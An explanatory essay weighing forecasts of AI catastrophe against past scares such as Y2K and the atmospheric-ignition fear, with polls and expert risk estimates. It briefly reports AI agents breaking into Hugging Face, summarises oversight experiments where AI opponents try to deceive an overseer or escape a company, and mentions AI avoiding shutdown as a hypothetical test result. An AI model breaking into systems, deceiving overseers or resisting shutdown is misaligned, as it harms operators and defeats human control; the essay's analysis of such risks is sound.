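Some predictions of catastrophe fail because people believe them and act on them. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The warning was not a false alarm. Governments later agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer is recovering. Predictions of mass starvation are a more mixed case. In the decades when people feared it, plant breeders developed much more productive wheat and rice, partly because of that fear.

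The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Popular books predicted social collapse, but very little went wrong, and many people decided that the bug had been a hoax. *On AI Doom* argues that many systems would have failed if the world had not spent an estimated $300–600 billion on repairs.

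Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia prepared much less for the Year 2000 bug than the United States and also had few problems. This may be because they relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere. It seems likely that the bug was real, that some of the repairs were unnecessary, and that the predictions of collapse were never justified. A few failures still occurred, including one in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome.

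The year 2000 bug was easier to test for in advance than AI catastrophe is. Engineers set a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000 and watched what happened, so a sceptical manager did not have to trust anyone's forecast. AI developers can run a model in an artificial emergency, but they have no comparable test for how a superintelligence would behave.

A false alarm can also do little harm if people respond sensibly. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and by 1975 they had decided to resume them under containment rules. *On AI Doom* describes this as good practice because the scientists were cautious while they knew little and relaxed when the evidence improved. They could do this because the pause was short and they could study the risk during it. Neither condition is guaranteed with AI, particularly if rivals refuse to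 pause.

Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial's claim that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because people don't decide to restrain something unless somebody has persuaded them that it is dangerous. If the claim is right, the history of averted disasters is a reason both to be hopeful about AI and to listen to warnings.

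### Can a 10% forecast be wrong?

Mueller's cleverest complaint is that predictions given as probabilities are hard to discredit. Morgenthau said that war was certain, so he lost credibility as the years passed without one. Mueller calls today's alarmists "more cagey". If humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say they were "90 percent right".

He is correct that survival would barely count against them. Suppose someone thinks the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving is 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. After ten years of survival, this person should lower the weight on the 10% figure from 50% to 47%. Even after five such decades, with the same risk in each, the weight would be 37%.

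But this is true of all forecasts of unlikely events, including reassuring ones. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could claim after ten years to have been 99.9% right. If an engineer says that a dam has a 10% chance of failing in the next decade, one decade can't refute that either, but the people living below the dam would still want to know whether the engineer had good reasons. Mueller does not discuss anybody's reasons for worrying about AI. His essay came out two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but he doesn't mention the break-in or any AI system.

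Some forecasters are also much less cagey than Mueller suggests. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up its argument. On the book's website, in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they write that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to graduate from high school. That implies a risk of more than about 50% within about 18 years. If those children graduate, the forecast will look bad, and Mueller's comparison with Morgenthau will look fair.

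People who give lower figures can make them easier to test by forecasting smaller events. Suppose that one in every 100 serious incidents in which AI systems escape control and do damage would end in extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade would then require about ten serious incidents, because the chance of surviving ten is 0.99^10, or about 90%. A decade with no serious incidents would be strong evidence that 10% was too high, while 50 incidents would suggest that it was too low.

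The false alarm argument still has some force for partial disasters and near misses, because they leave witnesses. People who expect a catastrophe can say which of these incidents they expect first and how soon. If those incidents keep not happening and the forecasters keep moving the date, we should trust the forecasters less. This test doesn't work for every theory of AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence would behave well until it was sure of winning should expect few warnings, so a decade without incidents would be little evidence for or against that scenario.

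### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Physicists once settled a fear of human extinction without waiting to see what happened. In 1942, about eight of them were working in Berkeley on the theory of the atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, told the story in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

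Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release enough energy to make the nitrogen around them fuse too, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to run Los Alamos, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

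Teller later asked Emil Konopinski to examine the problem more carefully. In August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report. Bethe maintained that the question had been settled before the test.

The report compares how fast heated air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy, because a nuclear fire can spread only if the gain is faster in each newly heated region. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. Dividing the rate of loss by the rate of gain gives a safety factor, and the fire goes out if this factor is above 1.

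Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know all the numbers they needed, so they deliberately chose pessimistic ones. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, although most such collisions would not cause fusion. Even so, at lower temperatures the air would lose thousands of times as much energy as fusion supplied. This ratio, the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, which they found disquieting, and reached a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

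A factor of 1.6 sounds uncomfortably small, but it was not the only protection. A brief flash of heat in a small space would not be enough, because the fast particles would fly out of it before they could react. The bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of about 57 metres. According to the report, that would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, which is bigger than most houses. In a region that large, the electrons would also pass a good deal of extra energy to the radiation, cooling the air further. (Physicists call this process Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.)

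The report's summary calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but on the last page Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that they could not exclude some more complicated kind of burning. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Later physicists did that work, and in 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that the oceans could sustain a chain reaction only if they contained about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do. Even then, starting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest one ever exploded.

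While specialists were settling the question, eminent people outside the field kept worrying. Before an underwater test in 1946, Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, feared the bomb might make the sea explode. His reputation was a good reason to check the specialists' calculation, but once others had checked it, his reputation was no reason to doubt it. There is no such calculation for AI, so the opinions of eminent people are still a large part of the evidence.

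### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story, "approximately three in one million", may not have come from any calculation. It appears in the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than this, but the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

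Bethe rejected this account. He told Horgan that Compton was still worried years later because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

People who repeat the story often change the number too. Horgan's article gives one in three million, and a 2025 paper on controlling AI gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high. These changes don't affect the physics, but they matter to anyone who wants to use Compton's limit as a precedent for acceptable risk.

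Three in a million is a strict limit but not an absurd one. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so it means about 7,000 expected deaths, which is few by the standards of the Second World War. A 0.1% chance of extinction from AI would be more than 300 times Compton's limit, and a 10% chance more than 30,000 times. According to Buck, Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that he and Oppenheimer nonetheless kept working on the bomb while they tried to quantify the risk, because they feared that Germany would build one first. AI companies now give a similar reason for continuing, though their rivals are mostly other companies.

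A risk as low as three in a million is also very hard to establish, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that physicists have made a serious mistake, and one chance in 100 that, if they have, the atmosphere can burn. The overall risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times the limit, even if the calculation gives zero. Nuclear physicists have made serious mistakes, as in 1954, when they expected about 6 megatons from an American test called Castle Bravo and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Independent checks and wide safety margins reduce this problem, and the calculations about igniting the atmosphere eventually had both.

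### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, who had earlier compared AI with an asteroid, asked AI companies to do their own version of the calculation before releasing a superintelligence. They would calculate the probability that people lose control of it, which he calls the Compton constant. His own figure was 90%. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

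Tegmark and his students at MIT introduced the term in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), a paper about using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead on a rating scale like the one used in chess. A chess player with that lead should score about ten points out of eleven. The estimates ranged from 52% in a debating game to 9% in a game about an AI trying to escape from a company.

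The paper also shows why a single risk estimate may not be enough. If companies run the same risk p of losing control in each round, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below one half after seven rounds at a risk of 10%, after 69 rounds at 1%, and after about 231,000 rounds at Compton's three in a million. A company that releases a new superintelligence every year therefore needs a much lower risk per release than one that releases only one. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers might learn from each success or face a harder problem each time.

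None of this comes close to what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did. A failure rate in a game describes only that game, and the deceptive models were following the researchers' instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues call their settings simplified and their work a small first step. They also note that experts put the probability of losing control anywhere from negligible to very high.

The deeper objection is that nobody has a theory of AI comparable to nuclear physics. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) recounts a scene in which General Leslie Groves hopes to hear that the chance of destroying the world is zero, and Oppenheimer tells him not to expect that from theory alone. But nuclear theory put the chance very close to zero. Physicists knew which reactions were possible, how much energy each would release and how hot air loses heat. Where they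 were unsure, they could assume the worst and still get a reassuring answer. An argument about AI can give anything from almost no risk to near-certain catastrophe, depending on whether we assume the best or the worst at every step. An honest calculation of the Compton constant would probably produce a range so wide that both sides could claim it supported them.

Part of the 1946 argument has a counterpart in AI. One reason the air could not burn was that no bomb was big enough to heat it sufficiently, however the nitrogen reacted. Similarly, a developer may be able to show that a particular model is too weak to take control of anything, whatever its goals. Tests of dangerous abilities can support that argument without a theory of how goals form. But the argument gets weaker as models improve and would not work for a superintelligence, so companies that relied on it would need a different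 argument before they built one.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recommends reading the bomb's history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against using it as a map. This advice suits the case of atmospheric ignition well. The physicists took a strange fear seriously, gave it to people who could analyse it, and chose pessimistic assumptions. AI developers can do the same, although the physicists' equations don't apply to AI.

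### Uranium with an unknown threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a version of the burning atmosphere in which nobody can do the calculation. In their scenario, nuclear power stations become more profitable the more highly enriched their uranium is, until at some unknown level the fuel explodes and ignites the atmosphere. Half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, each saying that it would rather take part than watch. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is "a little like" the race to build superintelligence.

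The story explains well why a run of successes may not be reassuring. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0% to 100% enrichment. Each safe step then makes the next one more dangerous, even though it also makes earlier warnings look more foolish. If the companies have safely reached 20%, going on to 30% carries a risk of 10 in 80, or 12.5%. If they have safely reached 80%, going on to 90% carries a risk of 10 in 20, or 50%.

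But that result assumes that there is a threshold, which sceptics deny. Suppose instead that there is initially an even chance that no level of enrichment is dangerous. Once the companies have safely reached 80%, the chance that there is no threshold has risen to 83%, and the risk of the next step is about 8% instead of 50%. That is still far too high a risk of killing everyone for a bit more profit. But Mueller and the two authors could draw different conclusions from the same years of safe progress because they began with different beliefs about whether the danger existed.

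The uranium story also assumes that only enrichment matters and that the fuel behaves perfectly until it explodes. AI companies can try to make a model safer at a given level of ability by training it differently or limiting what it can do. They may also get warnings, as when agents attacked Hugging Face well before any AI system could have taken control of the world. If AI keeps misbehaving in small ways before it can misbehave in large ones, companies may find out roughly where the threshold is. They would still have to stop before reaching it, when, in the story, uranium is most profitable.

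## Where the public, forecasters and governments rank AI among threats

Pollsters, forecasters and governments have drawn up lists of threats that include AI. The public usually ranks nuclear war far above AI as a possible cause of extinction. Many people who study extinction professionally rank AI first, and governments have mostly avoided ranking it.

### Nuclear war, AI and aliens on one list

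The polling company YouGov asks people to choose up to three threats that they consider "the most likely to cause human extinction" from a list that includes nuclear war and alien invasion. In its September 2016 poll of the British public, 38% picked nuclear war and 2% an alien invasion, about as many as picked zombies. Only 5% picked robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

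YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults the question on 21–23 January 2022. AI had risen only to 7%, level with solar flares and well behind "the bees dying out", at 16%. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the statement on extinction risk, it was at 17%. YouGov has since asked adult US citizens the same question, surveying 1,128 on 14–16 August 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and 1,101 on 25–27 September for *The Rapture* (2025).

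| Cause picked | Britain, 2016 | Britain, Jan 2022 | Britain, 2023 | US, Aug 2025 | US, Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 38% | 34% | 35% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| An asteroid | 26% | 25% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| An alien invasion | 2% | 2% | not reported | 2% | 2% |

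So the public takes AI more seriously than an alien invasion but less seriously than nuclear war. The fall from 16% to 12% among Americans may not mean much, because each poll has a margin of error of almost four points and the September survey was mainly about the Rapture, the belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. In that survey, a religious apocalypse ranked slightly above AI.

News can change the order quickly. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, YouGov found that the share of Britons picking nuclear war had jumped from 43% to 61%, while the shares for every other cause stayed about the same. The shift may have been sensible, since the invasion probably did make nuclear war more likely, but its size doesn't measure how much the risk rose.

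The limit of three answers also affects the result. Someone who picks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic can't pick AI, however dangerous they think it is. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats picked climate change but only 12% of Republicans did, and Republicans were somewhat more likely to pick AI (18%, compared with 12% of Democrats). Some Republicans may have picked AI only because they hadn't used an answer on climate change.

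In the 2022 survey, YouGov also asked Britons whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat, and 84% said yes for a pandemic, 79% for nuclear war, 43% for AI and 15% for an alien invasion. Hodan Omaar thought planning for an alien invasion was self-evidently preposterous, and 62% of respondents opposed it. People also wanted plans for threats they did not consider especially likely to end humanity. Only 16% picked the death of the bees as a likely cause of extinction, but 72% wanted a plan for it, presumably because losing the bees would be very harmful even if humanity survived. Support for an AI plan rose from 27% in 2016 to 64% in 2023, when it was about as popular as a plan for asteroids.

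### Concern, likelihood and the most likely cause

From 7 to 11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. It asked how likely each was to end the human race and, unless the person had called it impossible, how concerned they were about it. The second question resembled one in a larger poll earlier that month, which asked how concerned people were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

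AI ranked fifth of nine threats by concern but third from the bottom by likelihood. Some 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about it, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons, 66% for world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 25% for an alien invasion. On likelihood, 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for aliens. An act of God ranked well above AI on likelihood, at 62%, but below it on concern, at 42%, perhaps because some believers expect God to end the world and are not worried by the prospect.

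These figures can't all be taken at face value. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That is fewer than were concerned about AI alone, and far fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons, yet anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons ought to be concerned about extinction in general. YouGov explains the gap as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific possibility seems more probable than the general one that includes it. Naming a threat makes people more worried about it, so a question about AI alone will tend to overstate how much people worry about AI unprompted.

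The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults that same month and got a result that looks very different. It estimated that only 4% of Americans thought AI the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. AI's figure was the lowest for any of the five specific causes offered.

The 44% and 4% figures are compatible because they come from different questions. Suppose 100 people all think nuclear war is very likely to end humanity, and 44 of them also think AI is somewhat likely to. If a pollster asks them to rate each cause separately, AI scores 44%. If the pollster asks for the single most likely cause, all 100 choose nuclear war. A campaigner could quote the first figure and a sceptic the second, and both would be accurate but give opposite impressions of public opinion.

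YouGov's likelihood question also had no time limit, so people could have been thinking of the distant future. When Rethink Priorities set a limit, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. It also asked how much people worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities notes that people who say they are "concerned" about an event could mean that they think it probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it.

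Survey results also depend on whether respondents are given a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. For climate change, the unprompted figure was higher, at 58% compared with 38% on the list. Most people filled in all three blanks, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, so one would expect the unprompted figure for AI to be higher too, not lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may have already thought of it but feared looking silly.

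### What Americans said in 2025 and 2026

Polls in 2025 showed the same contradiction, with larger numbers. In September, 12% of Americans picked AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction. In October, 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed for Yahoo News said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public opinion can't have changed that much in a few weeks, but respondents to the second question did not have to weigh AI against nuclear war.

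Concern has both fallen and risen since 2023. In November of that year, 43% of the 1,989 American adults polled by YouGov (2023) chose one of the top two answers to its question about concern. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was 36% in a similar poll a year later. Concern then rose again, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports 61% for liberals in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives stayed almost level at 44%.

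That September was unusual because Jacob Coxon resigned and public warnings followed. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also gives about two-thirds. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) seems to report the same result, but its title describes seeing a moderate chance as fear.

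On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some of the rise from 46% in April 2023 is probably real, but the earlier question asked about worry that AI will end the human race, and it is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose AI agents. Most discussion of superintelligence is about AI agents acting on their own, so a high figure for concern about "AI" doesn't show agreement with the people who warn about loss of control.

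People can believe that AI may end humanity and still not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Some 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The 25% in the title are those who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they make up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. "Don't care" is a harsh reading, since some of these voters may think extinction is a long way off or that no politician can prevent it, and others may have ticked "likely" without much thought. The poll predates the September warnings, so the share who name AI as a top issue may be higher now.

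Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears covers everyday worries as well as disasters. In 2025, 53.7% of respondents said they were afraid or very afraid of Russia using nuclear weapons and 52.3% of biological warfare, with AI replacing workers a little further down (Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025)). In October 2026, AI harming politics ranked third and AI harming the economy seventh, both ahead of a loved one falling seriously ill. Neither AI fear was about extinction. If Chapman used the same method in 2026, the AI fears ranked higher because more people hold them. Those who fear for their families may still feel that fear far more intensely, so the ranking doesn't support Tangermann's conclusion that people are more scared of AI than of a loved one's terminal diagnosis. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman,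 warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

Answers about AI also depend on people's attitudes to the end of the world. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports on a study of 1,409 people by the social psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, which found that about one in three Americans considers an apocalypse personal and imminent. Those who expect the world to end in their lifetimes tend to rate climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe threats. A rise in concern about AI could therefore be part of a broader rise in pessimism, and researchers can distinguish the two only with a poll that tracks several threats.

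Polls like these are good evidence of what voters might accept. Quinnipiac found that 86% would support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But these polls are poor evidence about the risk itself, because few respondents have studied it. A quarter of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about alien invasion, but their concern doesn't make an invasion more likely.

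### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known expert ranking is by the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years:

| Threat | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
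| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All threats, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord's ranking is almost the reverse of the public's. He considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, which comes first in every YouGov poll. The rankings differ partly because Ord is measuring the risk of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a permanent collapse or a future in which people survive but can never regain control. He rates nuclear war low because he thinks humanity would probably recover from one, even after hundreds of millions of deaths.

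Astronomers can support the asteroid figure with craters and telescope surveys, while the AI figure is Ord's own judgement after weighing the arguments. He calls the case for AI risk "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", but adds that a speculative case for a large risk can be more important than a solid case for a tiny one.

Ord warns that any of the estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. This matters more for some comparisons than for others. If AI's true figure were 1 in 30 and nuclear war's 3 in 1,000, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. But if AI's were 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics' 1 in 10, the top two would change places. So within Ord's own margin, AI's lead over nuclear war is safe and its lead over engineered pandemics is not. (Someone who rejects the arguments about misaligned AI altogether will think the AI figure wrong by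 far more than a factor of three.)

80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* compares Ord's asteroid figure with the April 2023 poll, in which 37% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by asteroid. Ord advises 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. The organization ranks AI and catastrophic pandemics as the most pressing problems. Its ranking gives extra weight to problems that few people are working on, so a threat can move down the list because governments have started to take it seriously, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

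### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One person's estimates may reflect that person's temperament, so the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people debate their estimates for several months in 2022. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Most of them had no special knowledge of extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

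Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that mixed teams, where they could see each other's reasons and revise their forecasts. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. No one can score a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so on some questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

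The tournament had separate questions about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, which for this purpose meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. These were the median forecasts for 2100, with experts on each threat answering for that threat:

| Threat | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
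|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about everything, and they put the probability of extinction by AI about eight times as high. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely of the three to cause extinction. For catastrophe, the experts ranked AI first, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first.

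AI does worse on extinction because forecasters think an AI catastrophe would be less likely to leave survivors. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure gives about 18% for AI but only about 2% for nuclear war. For the experts it is 25% and 7%. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what any individual thinks.)

Most surprisingly, months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Several explanations are possible. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on AI risk, so the experts may have been unusually worried from the start. Superforecasters tend to begin from base rates, which are low for anything that has never happened, and they may have relied on them too heavily. They had also shown their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows whether it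 carries over to forecasts for 2100.

To find the source of the disagreement, the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent weeks discussing only that. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side could describe the other's arguments, so the disagreement apparently didn't come from misunderstanding. Nor did the groups expect very different things in the next few years. The sceptics thought that powerful AI would take longer to transform the world and that people would respond to dangers as they appeared. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, and both gave AI a substantial chance of doing humanity grave harm in that time.

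The researchers also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer to agreement. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The Hugging Face break-in was a step in this direction, but if the participants predicted their own reactions accurately, it should not have changed many of their views by much.

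A second follow-up, in 2025, checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts had been clearly more accurate overall, and the more accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

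How much this should raise the superforecasters' 0.38% depends on how they reached it. Suppose a forecaster gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1.9% chance of killing everyone if it did. Raising the 20% to 80% because of recent progress would bring the total to about 1.5%, four times as high but still half the experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, and a mathematics medal is little evidence either way. A forecaster whose low number came entirely from doubting that AI would progress has much more reason to change it.

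The tournament's figures are four years old, and the participants might give different ones today. They are still useful because few studies have asked the same people about AI and nuclear war in the same way. Participants rated AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but disagreed about which was more likely to cause a catastrophe. That overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single number.

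### Individual estimates in 2026

Public figures usually give a number for the risk from AI alone. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate drew much attention in September 2026, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Axios reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%.

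Hinton and Hubinger give similar-sounding estimates with different deadlines. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within 30 years would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, well above Hinton's range. The risk need not stay constant, though, and someone might expect most of it to come in the next ten years. Amodei's figure covers a wider range of outcomes than either of theirs. These differences mean the percentages can't be directly compared.

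Yann LeCun is unusual in comparing AI directly with another threat. He thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The tournament's superforecasters would partly agree. They thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. If by "doom" LeCun means human extinction, and by "holocaust" a war that kills hundreds of millions, he is comparing the worst outcome of AI with a milder outcome of nuclear war, and his ranking could be right even if AI is the greater extinction risk.

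LeCun also calls any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess. Hinton, who disagrees with him about much else, likewise told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can still be informative when it comes from someone who has spent fifty years on neural networks, but the difference between 10% and 20% probably isn't. These estimates show that several people with detailed knowledge of AI consider the risk far too high to ignore. They don't show that most experts agree, because journalists tend to quote people with striking numbers.

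### Official risk assessments

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring the government to assess threats that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, produced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It covers six threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI. RAND judged that the natural risks were steady and that the risks that depend on human activity, including AI, were rising or likely to rise over the next decade.

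That puts AI on the same official list as nuclear war, as the 2023 signatories wanted, but doesn't rank it against the other threats. RAND could give frequencies for asteroids and eruptions, but for AI it described ways it could cause harm, stressed how uncertain they were, and gave no comparable probability. It treated AI largely as something that could worsen the other threats, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or by destabilising nuclear deterrence.

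This raises a problem for every ranking in this section. If a terrorist uses an AI system to make a virus that kills a billion people, the deaths could count under AI, engineered pandemics or both. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic catastrophe, and AI would be essential to a third of that. Counting this third under AI instead lowers the figure for pandemics from 3% to 2% and adds a percentage point to AI, without changing the total risk. Ord's table avoids some of this problem by listing only "unaligned" AI. YouGov's respondents had to decide for themselves what "robots / artificial intelligence" covered, and Quinnipiac's result suggests that many of them would have had misuse in mind.

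Britain's *National Risk Register* is closer to a true ranking. Officials take a reasonable worst case for each emergency and plot it on a chart by its impact and its likelihood over the next two or five years. In the 2025 edition, they rate a pandemic's impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as between 5% and 25%. AI in general is not on the chart. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other emergencies more likely or more harmful, and discusses it in a separate analysis published the same year.

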